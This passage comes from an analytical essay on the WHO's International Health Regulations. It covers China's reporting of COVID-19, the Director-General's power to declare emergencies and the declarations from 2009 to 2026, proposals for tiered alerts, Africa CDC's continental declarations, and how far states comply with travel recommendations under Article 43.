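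Whether China met its deadlines depends on when they began. It answered the Article 10 request on the same day, but if the request of 1 January counts, the answer took about two days. The duty to notify is harder to judge. A cluster of pneumonia with no known cause was plainly unusual, and illness severe enough to fill hospital beds in a city of more than 10 million people could easily count as serious. If the national authorities learned of it on 30 or 31 December, the 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification would have run out on 2 or 3 January. The briefing on 3 January came at about that time, so China could argue that it was on time, or very nearly.

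The early laboratory results complicated the assessment further. Under Annex 2, countries must report even a single case of SARS. A careful official would also have reported a new virus that resembled the SARS virus, but the annex has no instructions for that situation.

China's handling of the genome is harder to defend. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of it by 2 January. Researchers in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open database, on 5 January, but it became public only on 11 January. Laboratories abroad needed the sequence to build tests, and the WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the release. Scientists need some time to check a result, but nine days was long for an outbreak in which, as the Panel puts it, viruses move within hours. The Regulations require a state to give laboratory results to the WHO where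 possible, and China could have done so after 2 January.

### Evidence of human transmission

Chinese officials gave the WHO a second briefing on 11 January. On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first known case outside China, in a woman who had traveled from Wuhan five days earlier, and Japan reported a case two or three days later. An infected traveler suggests that an outbreak is larger than reported, since few residents of a city fly abroad in any given week. On 15 January China agreed to let a WHO team visit Wuhan. A more complete list of cases followed on 16 January, almost two weeks after the verification request.

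In this period the WHO warned that the disease might pass between people and advised health workers to protect themselves. But according to the Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the WHO also kept saying that there was no definitive evidence of transmission between people. On 19 January, however, its regional office wrote on Twitter that there was evidence of limited human transmission. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that people were infecting one another and that health workers were among the sick. The first WHO mission to Wuhan took place on 20 and 21 January.

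China locked down Wuhan on 23 January. Until then there had been few restrictions on movement in the city, and people were traveling widely within China and abroad. By the day of the lockdown, China had reported 581 cases according to the Panel's companion report, but 830 according to its main report.

### The divided committee

On 22 January, the WHO convened its Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise the Director-General on whether to declare an emergency. The members were split, and remained so after a second day of discussion. According to the committee's statement, several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the Regulations had no level between a full emergency and none. The meeting ended without a recommendation to declare one, on the same day that China closed off Wuhan, one of its largest cities.

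Tedros then traveled to China. The committee met again after the visit and this time recommended a declaration, which Tedros made on 30 January. By then 18 other countries had reported 98 cases. The WHO had taken five days from the first signals to alert all governments, and another 25 to make the declaration.

### The two reviews of 2021

The Independent Panel concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It called the Regulations a conservative instrument that served "to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". It observed that open websites had spread the news from Wuhan within hours, while the formal procedures for confidentiality, verification and declaration took weeks. It also thought that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one.

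The Panel's chief criticism was that the WHO advised states according to the balance of the existing evidence. The Panel thought that for a new respiratory disease, the WHO should have told states to assume human-to-human transmission unless there was specific evidence against it. This would have been safer, because wrongly assuming transmission would waste some masks and isolation rooms, whereas wrongly assuming none would let the disease spread unnoticed. The Panel's rule would produce false alarms, though, and governments might pay less attention after several of them.

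The Panel also criticized China, saying in its interim report that local and national authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January. China protested to the WHO's Executive Board that it was being unfairly "judged" for a time when officials were still "understanding the unknown", according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. China pointed out that it had shut down Wuhan when only four other countries had reported infections, seven cases in total. This drastic step seems to have slowed the disease considerably, but it does not address the criticism about the weeks before it.

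Earlier action by the WHO might not have changed much. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the Panel, said that with an earlier declaration "we might still have ended up in the same place" (Medical Xpress, 2021). Most governments did too little even after 30 January. According to the interim report, only a minority took full advantage of the information they had.

In its main report, the Panel recommended that the Assembly give the WHO the power to publish information about potential pandemics immediately, without the approval of the government concerned, and to get access to outbreak sites at short notice. *No more pandemics!* (2021), the Panel's summary of its recommendations, calls for a new alert system "based on full transparency".

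A second inquiry was less critical of the Regulations. It was carried out by a Review Committee of experts, which the Regulations provide for, chaired by Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute. The committee reported to the Assembly in May 2021. It considered most of the rules sound and blamed poor compliance, especially with the duty to prepare. It found that many focal points lacked the authority and resources to do their job. The committee also proposed a new kind of warning, the World Alert and Response Notice, which the WHO could issue for an event that required urgent action but did not meet the criteria for an emergency.

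The two reviews disagree less than this suggests. The WHO would have received the genome and the case lists sooner if compliance had been better, as Wieler's committee would expect. But even with perfect compliance, it would still have had to follow its step-by-step procedures, and the Panel's criticism is strongest on that point.

### Did the WHO defer to China?

When the United States left the WHO, it cited the handling of COVID-19 and a lack of independence from member states. Critics often say more bluntly that the WHO repeated what China told it. The usual reply is that the WHO had no power to compel China to say anything else.

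The reply is largely right about access to information. The WHO could not enter Wuhan without permission, question doctors there or demand hospital records. The Panel's interim report calls the WHO's power to validate reports of outbreaks "gravely limited" and says that states have too little incentive to cooperate. The WHO also could not easily have used Article 10 to expose China, because China had not obviously turned down an offer of collaboration. It had attended the briefings, sent some data and eventually accepted a visit.

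But two important decisions did not depend on China's help. The WHO could have told governments from the start to assume that the disease was spreading between people. It already had enough grounds to advise health workers to take precautions. Almost all the evidence about transmission came from the Chinese authorities, so when the WHO said there was no definitive evidence, it was in effect saying that those authorities had not disclosed any.

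The WHO could also have convened the Emergency Committee earlier. The Panel could not establish in its interim report why the committee did not meet until the third week of January. The Director-General must consult the affected state before declaring an emergency, but if the two do not agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to the committee anyway. An objection from China could therefore have delayed the process only briefly.

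Scientists who wait for firm proof before announcing a conclusion would have behaved in much the same way, so this does not show that the WHO acted out of political deference. The Panel attributes the WHO's cautious advice to its established principles. The WHO also had a practical reason to avoid a quarrel, since it wanted data and a visit that only China could grant. In 2003, however, China admitted a WHO team to Guangdong on the day the WHO advised against travel there, so the WHO does not always lose access when it applies open pressure.

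On balance, the WHO's lack of power explains why it knew so little in the first half of January, but not why it gave governments so little warning about the gaps in its knowledge. A risk owner that cannot inspect has more reason to treat missing information as a sign of danger.

### What the amendments change

The 2024 amendments improve the rules on information only modestly. When officials have too little information to complete the flowchart, the WHO's amended text says that the state "should" keep the WHO advised and consult it "in a timely manner". The old text said "may", so the new wording is stronger but still not a firm duty. It would apply to a cluster like the one in Wuhan in its first days, when a government can most plausibly say that it does not yet know enough to notify.

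The stronger wording on sharing information after a country refuses to cooperate makes it harder for the WHO to justify staying silent. It would have made little difference in January 2020, because China was then cooperating, though slowly and only in part. The new national authorities could help focal points get answers from other ministries, if governments give them enough standing. But a government may appoint its existing focal point as the authority and change very little.

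The main limits on the WHO remain. It must still consult a government before it acts on an unofficial report, and it still needs an invitation to investigate on site. The confidentiality rules have barely changed. States did not adopt the Panel's proposals for immediate publication and for access at short notice, and they dropped the idea of a formal early warning below the level of an emergency.

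## The Director-General's power to declare an emergency

Under the Regulations, the Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), however the WHO learns of it. The Director-General must consult the affected government and take expert advice, but neither the government nor the experts can veto a declaration or make one. Declaring a PHEIC warns every government at once and lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations.

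### The definition and the evidence

Under Article 1, an event is a PHEIC if it is "extraordinary", endangers other states through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The threshold for notifying the WHO is lower, so governments should report many events that never become emergencies.

The three conditions are loose, and the 2024 amendments did not change them. The Regulations do not define "extraordinary", and they set no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. The disease need not have crossed a border, because a risk to other states is enough. The event need only "potentially" require a joint response. Read literally, the conditions cover a great many outbreaks. A Director-General can therefore act early on thin evidence, but cannot easily use the conditions to explain why one country's outbreak qualified and another's did not.

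Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected state or states
- the decision instrument in Annex 2
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
- scientific principles, the available evidence and "other relevant information"
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic

The article gives no item more weight than another. It is also unclear whether the risk to traffic should count for or against declaring an emergency. If other countries seem likely to close their borders, a Director-General could declare an emergency to advise them not to, or hold back for fear that a declaration would prompt the closures.

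### Consultation and the 48-hour rule

A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way must consult the government of the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations to issue. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The government can present its case to the committee but cannot delay the meeting to prepare.

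An affected government has more influence over the evidence than over the procedure. Article 12 requires the Director-General to decide whether an event is an emergency based on the information received, "in particular" from the country where the event is occurring.

The 2005 text referred to the state where an event "arises". The amended text that the WHO sent to governments in 2024 refers to the state or states where it "is occurring". The old wording suited an outbreak in one country better than an epidemic in dozens. The new wording appears to require the Director-General to consult every affected government, and there could be many in a pandemic, but the 48-hour limit still applies.

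### The Emergency Committee

The Director-General keeps a roster of experts, to which each State Party can add one name. For each event, the Director-General picks a committee from this roster or from the WHO's other expert panels, considering relevant expertise and geographical balance. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The mpox committee of 2022 had 16 members and 8 advisers, according to Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation from the WHO's secretariat for the Regulations. The WHO checks members for conflicts of interest before each meeting.

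The committee only advises the Director-General, who decides when it meets, sets its agenda and supplies its information, including a draft of any recommendations. Neither governments nor the committee itself can call a meeting, so a Director-General could avoid an inconvenient opinion by not convening the committee. The Review Committee that examined the Regulations after COVID-19 wanted the WHO to publish how it makes that decision. Dolea reports that WHO staff now consider whether to convene the committee in every rapid risk assessment, which they carry out internally soon after verifying an event.

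The committee meets in private. Under the 2005 text, the Director-General had to send governments the committee's views. The amended Article 49 also requires the names of the committee's members and the evidence behind the recommendations. This should make a weak argument easier to spot, although outsiders still cannot see how the discussion went.

### Ending an emergency

Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, but an emergency has no fixed length. The Director-General ends it after consulting the affected states and the committee. An affected state can also propose ending it.

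The 2005 text gave no test for when an emergency was over. Committees developed one in practice, and those for COVID-19 and mpox considered deaths, serious illness and spread. Under the amended Article 12, an emergency ends when the event "no longer meets the relevant definition". This rules out keeping an emergency in force merely because the attention is useful.

A declared emergency can last for years. The Director-General declared polio an emergency on 5 May 2014, and the declaration was still in force when the emergency committee met for the 35th time in May 2023. Temporary recommendations cannot continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after a declaration, so the Assembly passed a decision endorsing their continuation for polio, and did the same for COVID-19 in 2021. By early 2023 the polio committee recognized concerns about the length of the emergency and encouraged discussion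 of standing recommendations, which the Regulations make available for lasting risks.

### The pandemic emergency

The pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert added in 2024, is a PHEIC that results from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
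3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves all of government and society.

The Director-General first decides whether an event is a PHEIC and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency. A pandemic emergency must meet all four conditions, but a high risk is enough for the first three, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up. A chemical or radiation accident can never qualify as a pandemic emergency.

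States can expect much the same help and the same non-binding advice at the new level as at the existing one, because the amended articles on response and recommendations apply to any PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". The new level mainly adds a stronger signal. When the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal meaning under the Regulations, but many people took it more seriously than the formal declaration six weeks earlier.

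### The declarations since 2009

Directors-General declared nine emergencies between April 2009 and May 2026. The first, for H1N1 influenza, came on the day the first Emergency Committee met, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

| Emergency | First report to the WHO | Declaration | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 |
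| Polio | No single report | 5 May 2014 | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, second emergency | No single report | 14 August 2024 | – |
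| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

Polio and the 2024 mpox epidemic have no clear starting date because both diseases had been circulating for years. For Zika, the count starts with Brazil's report of an unusual number of babies with abnormally small heads, since Zika infection alone is usually mild.

The last column overstates the avoidable delay. A first report seldom shows that an event is extraordinary, and nobody could have expected a declaration over eastern Congo on 1 August 2018. The figures also don't account for how fast each outbreak was growing. The COVID-19 declaration, which critics call late, was the third fastest of the seven with a clear starting date. But a month's delay matters far more when a virus spreads through the air than when it spreads through contact with body fluids.

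By 2023, committees had considered three other events that the Director-General never declared emergencies. One was Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease on which a committee advised from July 2013 to September 2015. The others were yellow fever in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in Équateur, a province in the western Democratic Republic of the Congo, in May 2018.

### How consistently committees apply the criteria

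Hemmat et al. (2025) read all 101 statements that Emergency Committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023, and found that the committees applied the criteria inconsistently. In 2009, the committee supported declaring an emergency over H1N1 while acknowledging that it needed more information. The Zika committee gave "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason to declare one. Yet one argument against declaring MERS an emergency was that nobody had established transmission between people. In January 2020, a committee that knew the new coronavirus was spreading between people still did not recommend a declaration at its first meeting.

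The word "extraordinary" was also used inconsistently. The H1N1 statement did not use it when the emergency began, but the committee later justified ending the emergency by saying the event was no longer extraordinary. An earlier study by Lucia Mullen and colleagues of 66 statements, up to the first months of COVID-19, found that committees often did not explain which criteria an event had met.

These studies are better evidence of how committees explained their decisions than of how they reached them. A published statement is a summary that members agree on after a private meeting, so it may omit the argument that persuaded them. The diseases also differed, so opposite decisions under uncertainty may both have been reasonable. Ignorance about a new influenza virus, which could infect much of the world within months, is more alarming than ignorance about a disease that has mostly stayed inside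 hospitals. Still, if committees don't say which condition an event failed to meet, affected governments can't easily tell a scientific judgment from a political one.

Hemmat et al. found that statements issued since COVID-19 are more detailed and discuss the three criteria more. The improvement was uneven, however, and many of the COVID-19 statements still covered the criteria selectively.

In *Updating the International Health Regulations*, Patel and George suggest that the Emergency Committee and the Director-General use a scoring system with objective epidemiological criteria and record the evidence for each. They would then have to show their reasoning. Whether an event requires international coordination would be harder to score, because it depends on what governments are able and willing to do. Fidler argued in 2019 that declaring an emergency was never meant to be a purely epidemiological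 exercise and demands political leadership from the Director-General. The two positions are compatible if the score informs the decision but does not determine it.

### Eastern Congo, 2018–2019

The longest delay in the table was for the Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 in North Kivu and Ituri, two provinces in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where armed groups were fighting. The committee advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and Tedros followed its advice each time.

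The June refusal is the hardest to reconcile with the Regulations. By then infected people had crossed into Uganda, and the committee acknowledged that these cases "constitute international spread of disease" and called the outbreak an extraordinary event. But it advised against a declaration because it thought formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response.

The third condition in the definition is that the event may require a coordinated international response. Such a response was already under way, with WHO staff and foreign aid groups working in the region. The committee had replaced this condition with its own test of whether a declaration would be useful.

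There was some reason to ask that question. If a declaration had led other countries to restrict travel and trade, a poor region at war might have lost supplies and income while gaining little extra help. Patel and George quote an editorial in The Lancet that took the opposite view, accusing the committee of having "favoured local protectiveness over global galvanising". Nobody can be sure which effect would have been larger. However, weighing such consequences is a political task, and the Director-General was better placed to do it openly than a panel of experts whose job was to decide whether the event met the definition.

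The committee changed its advice on 17 July 2019, a month after the third refusal. The main new fact was a confirmed case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people, which members called the gateway to the rest of the country and the world. The case increased the danger, but it was inside the Congo, and earlier cases in Uganda had already shown that the disease could cross a border. Members also felt that the outbreak was getting too little attention, though Hemmat et al. observe that this is not one of the criteria, and they hoped a declaration would make the world "take notice and redouble our efforts".

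Under the definition, the case for an emergency was nearly as strong in June as in July. The members seem mostly to have changed their minds about what a declaration would achieve.

### Mpox, 2022

Mpox is a viral disease that causes fever and a painful rash, and was long found mainly in central and west Africa. On 7 May 2022 the United Kingdom notified the WHO of a case in a traveler from Nigeria, and the disease was soon spreading in many countries where it had been rare or absent. On 23 June the Emergency Committee advised that the outbreak needed close monitoring but was not an emergency. The committee thought the WHO's existing guidance was adequate, and Tedros agreed.

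The committee met again on 21 July but could not reach a consensus. Tedros declared an emergency two days later and told reporters that nine members had opposed the declaration and six had supported it. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency without a committee's support.

Tedros had the better case under the wording of the definition. A disease appearing in dozens of new countries within weeks was plainly extraordinary. It had spread across borders, and health officials in one country needed to know what those in others were learning about how people caught it. The obvious argument against a declaration was that mpox was killing very few people, but the definition does not mention severity. On the day of the declaration, Tedros reported more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five deaths.

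Tedros had faced a divided committee once before, over COVID-19 in January 2020, and had waited a week for it to agree. Between the two cases, the Review Committee had recommended that members should not have to reach a consensus and that their reports should set out any disagreement. Dolea says that reports now do this without naming the members on each side. A split among experts is useful to the Director-General as a sign that the evidence is ambiguous, but it does not show whether a false alarm or a late one would be worse.

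### Bundibugyo Ebola, May 2026

In 2026 Tedros declared an emergency before consulting a committee. The WHO (2026) reports that on 5 May it received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. A local laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, which was designed for a more common species of the virus, and all were negative. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative with no approved vaccine or treatment.

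Tedros made the declaration early on Sunday, 17 May. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) set out the evidence under the three parts of the definition. Ituri had 8 laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other. Both patients had traveled from the Congo, with no apparent link between them.

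Much of the WHO's argument was that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the official count. Eight of the first 13 samples analyzed in Kinshasa, which came from various areas, were positive. Two unconnected travelers had also carried the virus to the same foreign city, which suggested that many more people were infected at home. Unlike in January 2020, the WHO treated the gaps in its knowledge as a reason for alarm.

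Its first statement wrongly counted a confirmed case in Kinshasa, far from the outbreak. The WHO removed the case the same day because a confirmatory test had come back negative. A committee meeting might have allowed time to catch the error, but the argument for a declaration did not depend on that case, since the infections in Kampala were enough to show international spread.

The Director-General's legal power to act before hearing a committee is less certain than the WHO's statement suggests. The statement relies on the second paragraph of Article 12, under which the committee gives its views on temporary recommendations once the affected state agrees that there is an emergency. That paragraph does not mention the committee advising on whether an emergency exists. Both governments had been consulted, and Tedros cited "the need for urgent action" in his published remarks (WHO, 2026). But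 the fourth paragraph says the Director-General "shall consider" the committee's advice, among other things, when making the decision. A critic could argue that the Director-General cannot do so before the committee has given its advice.

The WHO's reading seems the better one. The second paragraph would make little sense if the committee had to rule on the emergency even when the Director-General and the affected government agreed there was one, and the third paragraph expressly covers disagreement between them. On this reading, a Director-General can skip the committee only if the affected government agrees. In January 2020, Tedros could have used the same shortcut only if China had accepted that there was an emergency.

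The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. The Director-General had gained about two days by acting first. The first committee, in 2009, also met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, so a committee can meet quickly. The long delays in the table came from committees' advice, and from Directors-General who accepted it or waited to ask for it.

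Declaring the emergency first also put the committee in an awkward position. In *WHO*, a news report for Health Policy Watch, Anderson (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, as saying that its prime aim was "to support the decision" and decide whether the event was an emergency. A panel can hardly do both with an open mind. Advising the WHO to withdraw a declaration it had already announced worldwide would also have damaged its credibility. The evidence was strong enough that the committee would probably have agreed anyway, but in a more doubtful case, its approval would carry less weight after a declaration than before one.

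Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said the WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that the WHO supports countries' work and does not replace it. The virus had spread for weeks, perhaps a couple of months, before anyone identified it, so the serious delay came before the WHO could have declared an emergency.

Tedros also had to decide, for the first time in a new emergency, whether the outbreak was a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert. He decided it was not, and the committee agreed. The May statement discusses the three conditions for a PHEIC in detail but gives no reasons on the four for a pandemic emergency. Tedros reached the same conclusion in August, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By then Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, so the disease was not spreading widely within several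 states. The epidemic in the Congo kept growing, and by 17 November the WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. An outbreak can therefore kill thousands of people without being a pandemic emergency, because the definition depends on how widely a disease spreads as well as how much harm it does.

### One alarm or several

The best-known objection to this system, which the COVID-19 committee raised in January 2020, is that it has no intermediate level between an emergency and no emergency. Patel and George argue that this leads to declarations that come too late or too early. They also link it to governments' failure to report events. In one survey they cite, between 20 and 30 percent of National Focal Points said they did not want to notify the WHO because of the harm that often follows a declaration. A milder alert might deter them less.

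Reformers have proposed several scales:

- The panel that reviewed the West African Ebola epidemic recommended in 2015 a single intermediate level below a PHEIC, but did not work out what would trigger it or what would follow.
- David Durrheim and colleagues proposed three levels of PHEIC in 2020. Level 1 is an outbreak in one country that could spread globally, level 2 is limited spread in several countries, and level 3 is continuing, wider spread in several countries. Each level has its own criteria and action plan.
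- The Berlin Institute of Global Health designed a scorecard that rates an outbreak on detection, treatment and prevention. Each item gets one to four points, and the total places the event on one of five tiers, from a national alert to a severe global one.

Durrheim's scale is simple enough to apply to past outbreaks. The Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo would have reached level 1 in 2018, many months before the actual declaration. COVID-19 would have reached level 2 by the committee's first meeting, when Thailand and Japan had already found cases. Bundibugyo would also have reached level 2 in May 2026. These results look sensible, but mpox would have reached level 3, the highest, in July 2022, with five deaths. A scale based on spread alone would have ranked it above an Ebola epidemic that was killing far more people.

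The WHO's secretariat has replied that an intermediate alert already exists. According to Dolea, the announcement that a committee will meet, which goes to governments through the WHO's information system, "constitutes already an 'Alert'". The announcement does serve as a warning, and an attentive health ministry will prepare when it sees one, but it contains no agreed criteria and no guidance on what to do. There is also no separate alert if the Director-General declares an emergency first, as in 2026.

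A single alarm is hard to misread. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), Jee, who sat on that committee, writes that one purpose of a declaration is to alert countries with weak health systems so that they prepare promptly. With five tiers, some governments might wait for the fourth before preparing. An affected state could also argue over every boundary between tiers, and other countries could still close their borders at the first tier.

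Governments added a level above the PHEIC. This would not have helped the COVID-19 committee, which had asked for an intermediate level below it. The new level may make matters worse if governments come to regard an ordinary PHEIC as the lesser alarm.

The WHO can achieve part of what reformers want by varying its advice with each country's risk instead of adding levels of alert. The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rated the risk from Bundibugyo as very high for the Congo, high for Uganda and its region, and low for the rest of the world, and gave each group of states different recommendations. Distant countries got a short list about informing travelers and detecting imported cases. This requires no new legal category, but it starts only after a declaration. An intermediate level would still be useful when the evidence is poor and experts disagree, if it came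 with specific actions.

### Africa's own declaration

During the talks on the 2024 amendments, several countries proposed letting the WHO declare regional emergencies. The proposal failed, but the African Union had already made the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) an autonomous agency in 2022 and given it the power to declare a public health emergency of continental security. The European Union created a similar power that year.

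Africa CDC made its first such declaration on 13 August 2024, over a surge of mpox in more than a dozen African countries. The WHO declared its own emergency the next day. Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene a committee, so the African declaration at most made it harder for that committee to advise against an emergency.

The argument for letting a regional body declare emergencies rests on two past emergencies. The WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, and it acted only after the disease had spread beyond the countries first affected. During COVID-19, African governments waited for vaccines while richer countries bought up the supply. A regional body that answers to African states has less reason to wait until countries elsewhere feel threatened.

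Africa CDC's power to declare a continental emergency has a thin legal basis. Its statute does not define such an emergency or set criteria for one, and requires only close consultation with affected member states. The expert group that advised on mpox wrote its own definition and grouped its criteria into nine areas, including severity, the availability of medical products and public fear. A later group could choose different criteria. Separate declarations by Africa CDC and the WHO can also confuse governments about whose advice to follow, although the two agencies produced a joint mpox plan with a single budget by September 2024.

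*Day Zero* (2026), a statement from IPPS, an international secretariat for pandemic preparedness, records that when WHO Director-General Tedros declared the Bundibugyo emergency in May 2026, Africa CDC was still consulting its advisers on whether to declare its own.

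## What a declaration asks of states, and how far they comply

Whenever the Director-General declares an emergency, Article 15 of the Regulations requires them to issue temporary recommendations advising states how to respond. These can cover people, baggage, ships, aircraft and goods, so one set of recommendations may include advice to one government on tracing a patient's contacts and to another on whether to admit a shipment of meat.

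### Temporary and standing recommendations

Article 18 lists the advice that the WHO can give. For travelers, the options range from no special measures, through checks on travel history, medical examinations and vaccination, to quarantine and refusal of entry. The Regulations therefore allow some entry bans. But the list refers to refusing "suspect and affected persons", meaning people who may have been exposed or are already ill, a narrower group than everyone who has recently visited a country.

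Under Article 17, the WHO must not recommend measures that restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health well enough. The 2024 amendments added that the WHO should consider the need to keep health workers and medical supplies moving.

On 22 May 2026, for example, the WHO issued recommendations for the Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic. It asked the Congo and Uganda to screen all departing travelers with a questionnaire and a temperature check, and to stop patients and their contacts from traveling abroad except for medical evacuation. Health workers were to monitor each contact for 21 days, the longest time the disease takes to appear. The WHO did not recommend that other states suspend flights or refuse entry. It asked all states to report any measure affecting international traffic, and to report quarterly on how they were carrying out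 the recommendations.

This approach puts most of the work on the country of departure, where a check at one airport protects every destination. It depends on good contact tracing, because a thermometer cannot detect an infected person who has no fever yet. On 3 June Tedros said that health workers in the Congo were following up only about 45 percent of contacts and needed to reach more than 90 percent (WHO (2026)). So a distant government had some reason to doubt that exit controls would catch every infected traveller.

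Because temporary recommendations expire after three months, Tedros issued updated sets in August and November. Article 16 provides standing recommendations for risks that last for years. These do not require an emergency to be in force, but the Director-General must consult a Review Committee before issuing them. Tedros issued standing recommendations for COVID-19 and mpox in August 2023, three months after ending both emergencies.

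Both kinds of recommendation are only advice, but they have one legal effect. Article 43 requires a state to explain itself if it does more than the WHO recommends in a way that seriously disrupts travel or trade, but not if it does less. The Congo, for example, would not have had to explain itself under Article 43 if it had stopped screening travelers at its airports.

### Article 43

Article 43 lets states take health measures, such as entry bans, that go further than the WHO's advice. The measures must protect health at least as well as the advice would, and be no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the "appropriate level of health protection". The article does not specify who decides what level is appropriate, so a government that will not accept a single imported case can reject almost every alternative to a ban.

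The state must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific WHO guidance. If the evidence is insufficient, the state may act on whatever information is available.

Further duties apply to measures that significantly interfere with international traffic, which generally means refusing entry or departure, or delaying people or goods for more than 24 hours:

1. The state must inform the WHO within 48 hours of introducing the measure and give its public health reasons, with the relevant scientific information.
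2. The WHO passes this information to other states and may ask the state to reconsider.
3. The state must review the measure within three months.
4. Any country that the measure affects may ask for consultations to find a solution acceptable to both.

A state can meet all of Article 43's requirements and still keep its ban, and the Regulations contain no sanctions for a state that ignores them. The article mainly produces a record of states' reasons that other governments can examine, which is useful only if states supply those reasons.

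### Compliance in 2009, 2014 and 2020

During the H1N1 influenza emergency of 2009, the WHO advised states not to close borders or restrict travel. Argentina, Cuba, Ecuador and Peru nevertheless suspended flights from Mexico, where the first large outbreak had occurred, and China quarantined dozens of Mexican travelers, including people with no symptoms. At least 20 countries banned pork or live pigs from Mexico, the United States or Canada, according to press counts at the time. Egypt ordered the slaughter of its roughly 300,000 pigs before it had found any human cases.

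The pork bans were the least defensible of these measures, because people do not catch influenza from properly cooked pork. Stopping flights at least reduced the number of infected arrivals for a while. The press counts are based on what governments announced, so they are weak evidence of how many governments gave the WHO their reasons.

In August 2014, the Director-General recommended against any general ban on travel or trade in response to the West African Ebola epidemic. The independent panel that assessed the WHO's response in 2015 found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not called for. Rhymer and Speare (2017), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, compared travel policies with the WHO's advice and found that 58 of 196 countries, about 30%, had exceeded or disregarded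 it. This figure may be higher because the study used a broader definition of a restriction. Neither figure distinguishes governments that justified their measures from those that gave no justification.

Australia and Canada were among those that went further, and both stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries.

The best figures on whether states give reasons for their restrictions come from the first weeks of COVID-19. When Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, he recommended no travel or trade restrictions. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. About a week later, the WHO had identified 72 states with travel restrictions from official reports, government statements and news coverage. Only 23, just under a third, had reported their measures to the WHO. Counting every report as compliance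 is generous, because a state could report a ban without offering good evidence for it. The WHO could also have missed unreported measures that attracted little publicity, so the true share may be lower still.

The UN's tourism agency found that by 20 April all 217 countries and territories worldwide had travel restrictions, and 45 percent had completely or partly closed their borders to tourists. These figures don't show how many states breached the Regulations, because the agency counted any restriction, whether or not it exceeded the WHO's advice, and by April most countries had outbreaks of their own. The restrictions of early February are a better test of the Regulations, because the WHO's advice was then only days old and written for that situation.

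### The entry bans of 2026

When Tedros declared the Bundibugyo emergency on 17 May 2026, the WHO told all countries outside the affected region to keep their borders open and avoid restricting travel and trade. It said that border closures and such restrictions were products of fear with "no basis in science", and argued that they would push travelers toward unmonitored crossings and damage local economies and the response. It also said that airports outside the region did not need to screen arriving passengers.

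The United States barred many foreign travelers the next day. *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026), a dated record of the American measures, and later news reports show how the rules changed:

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| 18 May | A 30-day ban on most foreign nationals who had been in the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days; citizens and permanent residents exempt |
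| 22 May | Extension of the ban to permanent residents |
| 21 June, 13 July, 12 August | Renewals of the ban |
| 13 July | A "do-not-board" rule for citizens in the Congo, who must first spend 21 days in another country |
| 3 November | A signed statement from everyone flying to the United States that they have not been in the Congo for 21 days |

The CDC (2026) rated the immediate risk to the American public as low on the day it announced the first ban. It acted, according to its *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas* (2026), because screening cannot identify infected people who have no symptoms yet. That is true, but it does not explain why the ban covered South Sudan as well as the Congo and Uganda, the two countries where the first order cited confirmed virus.

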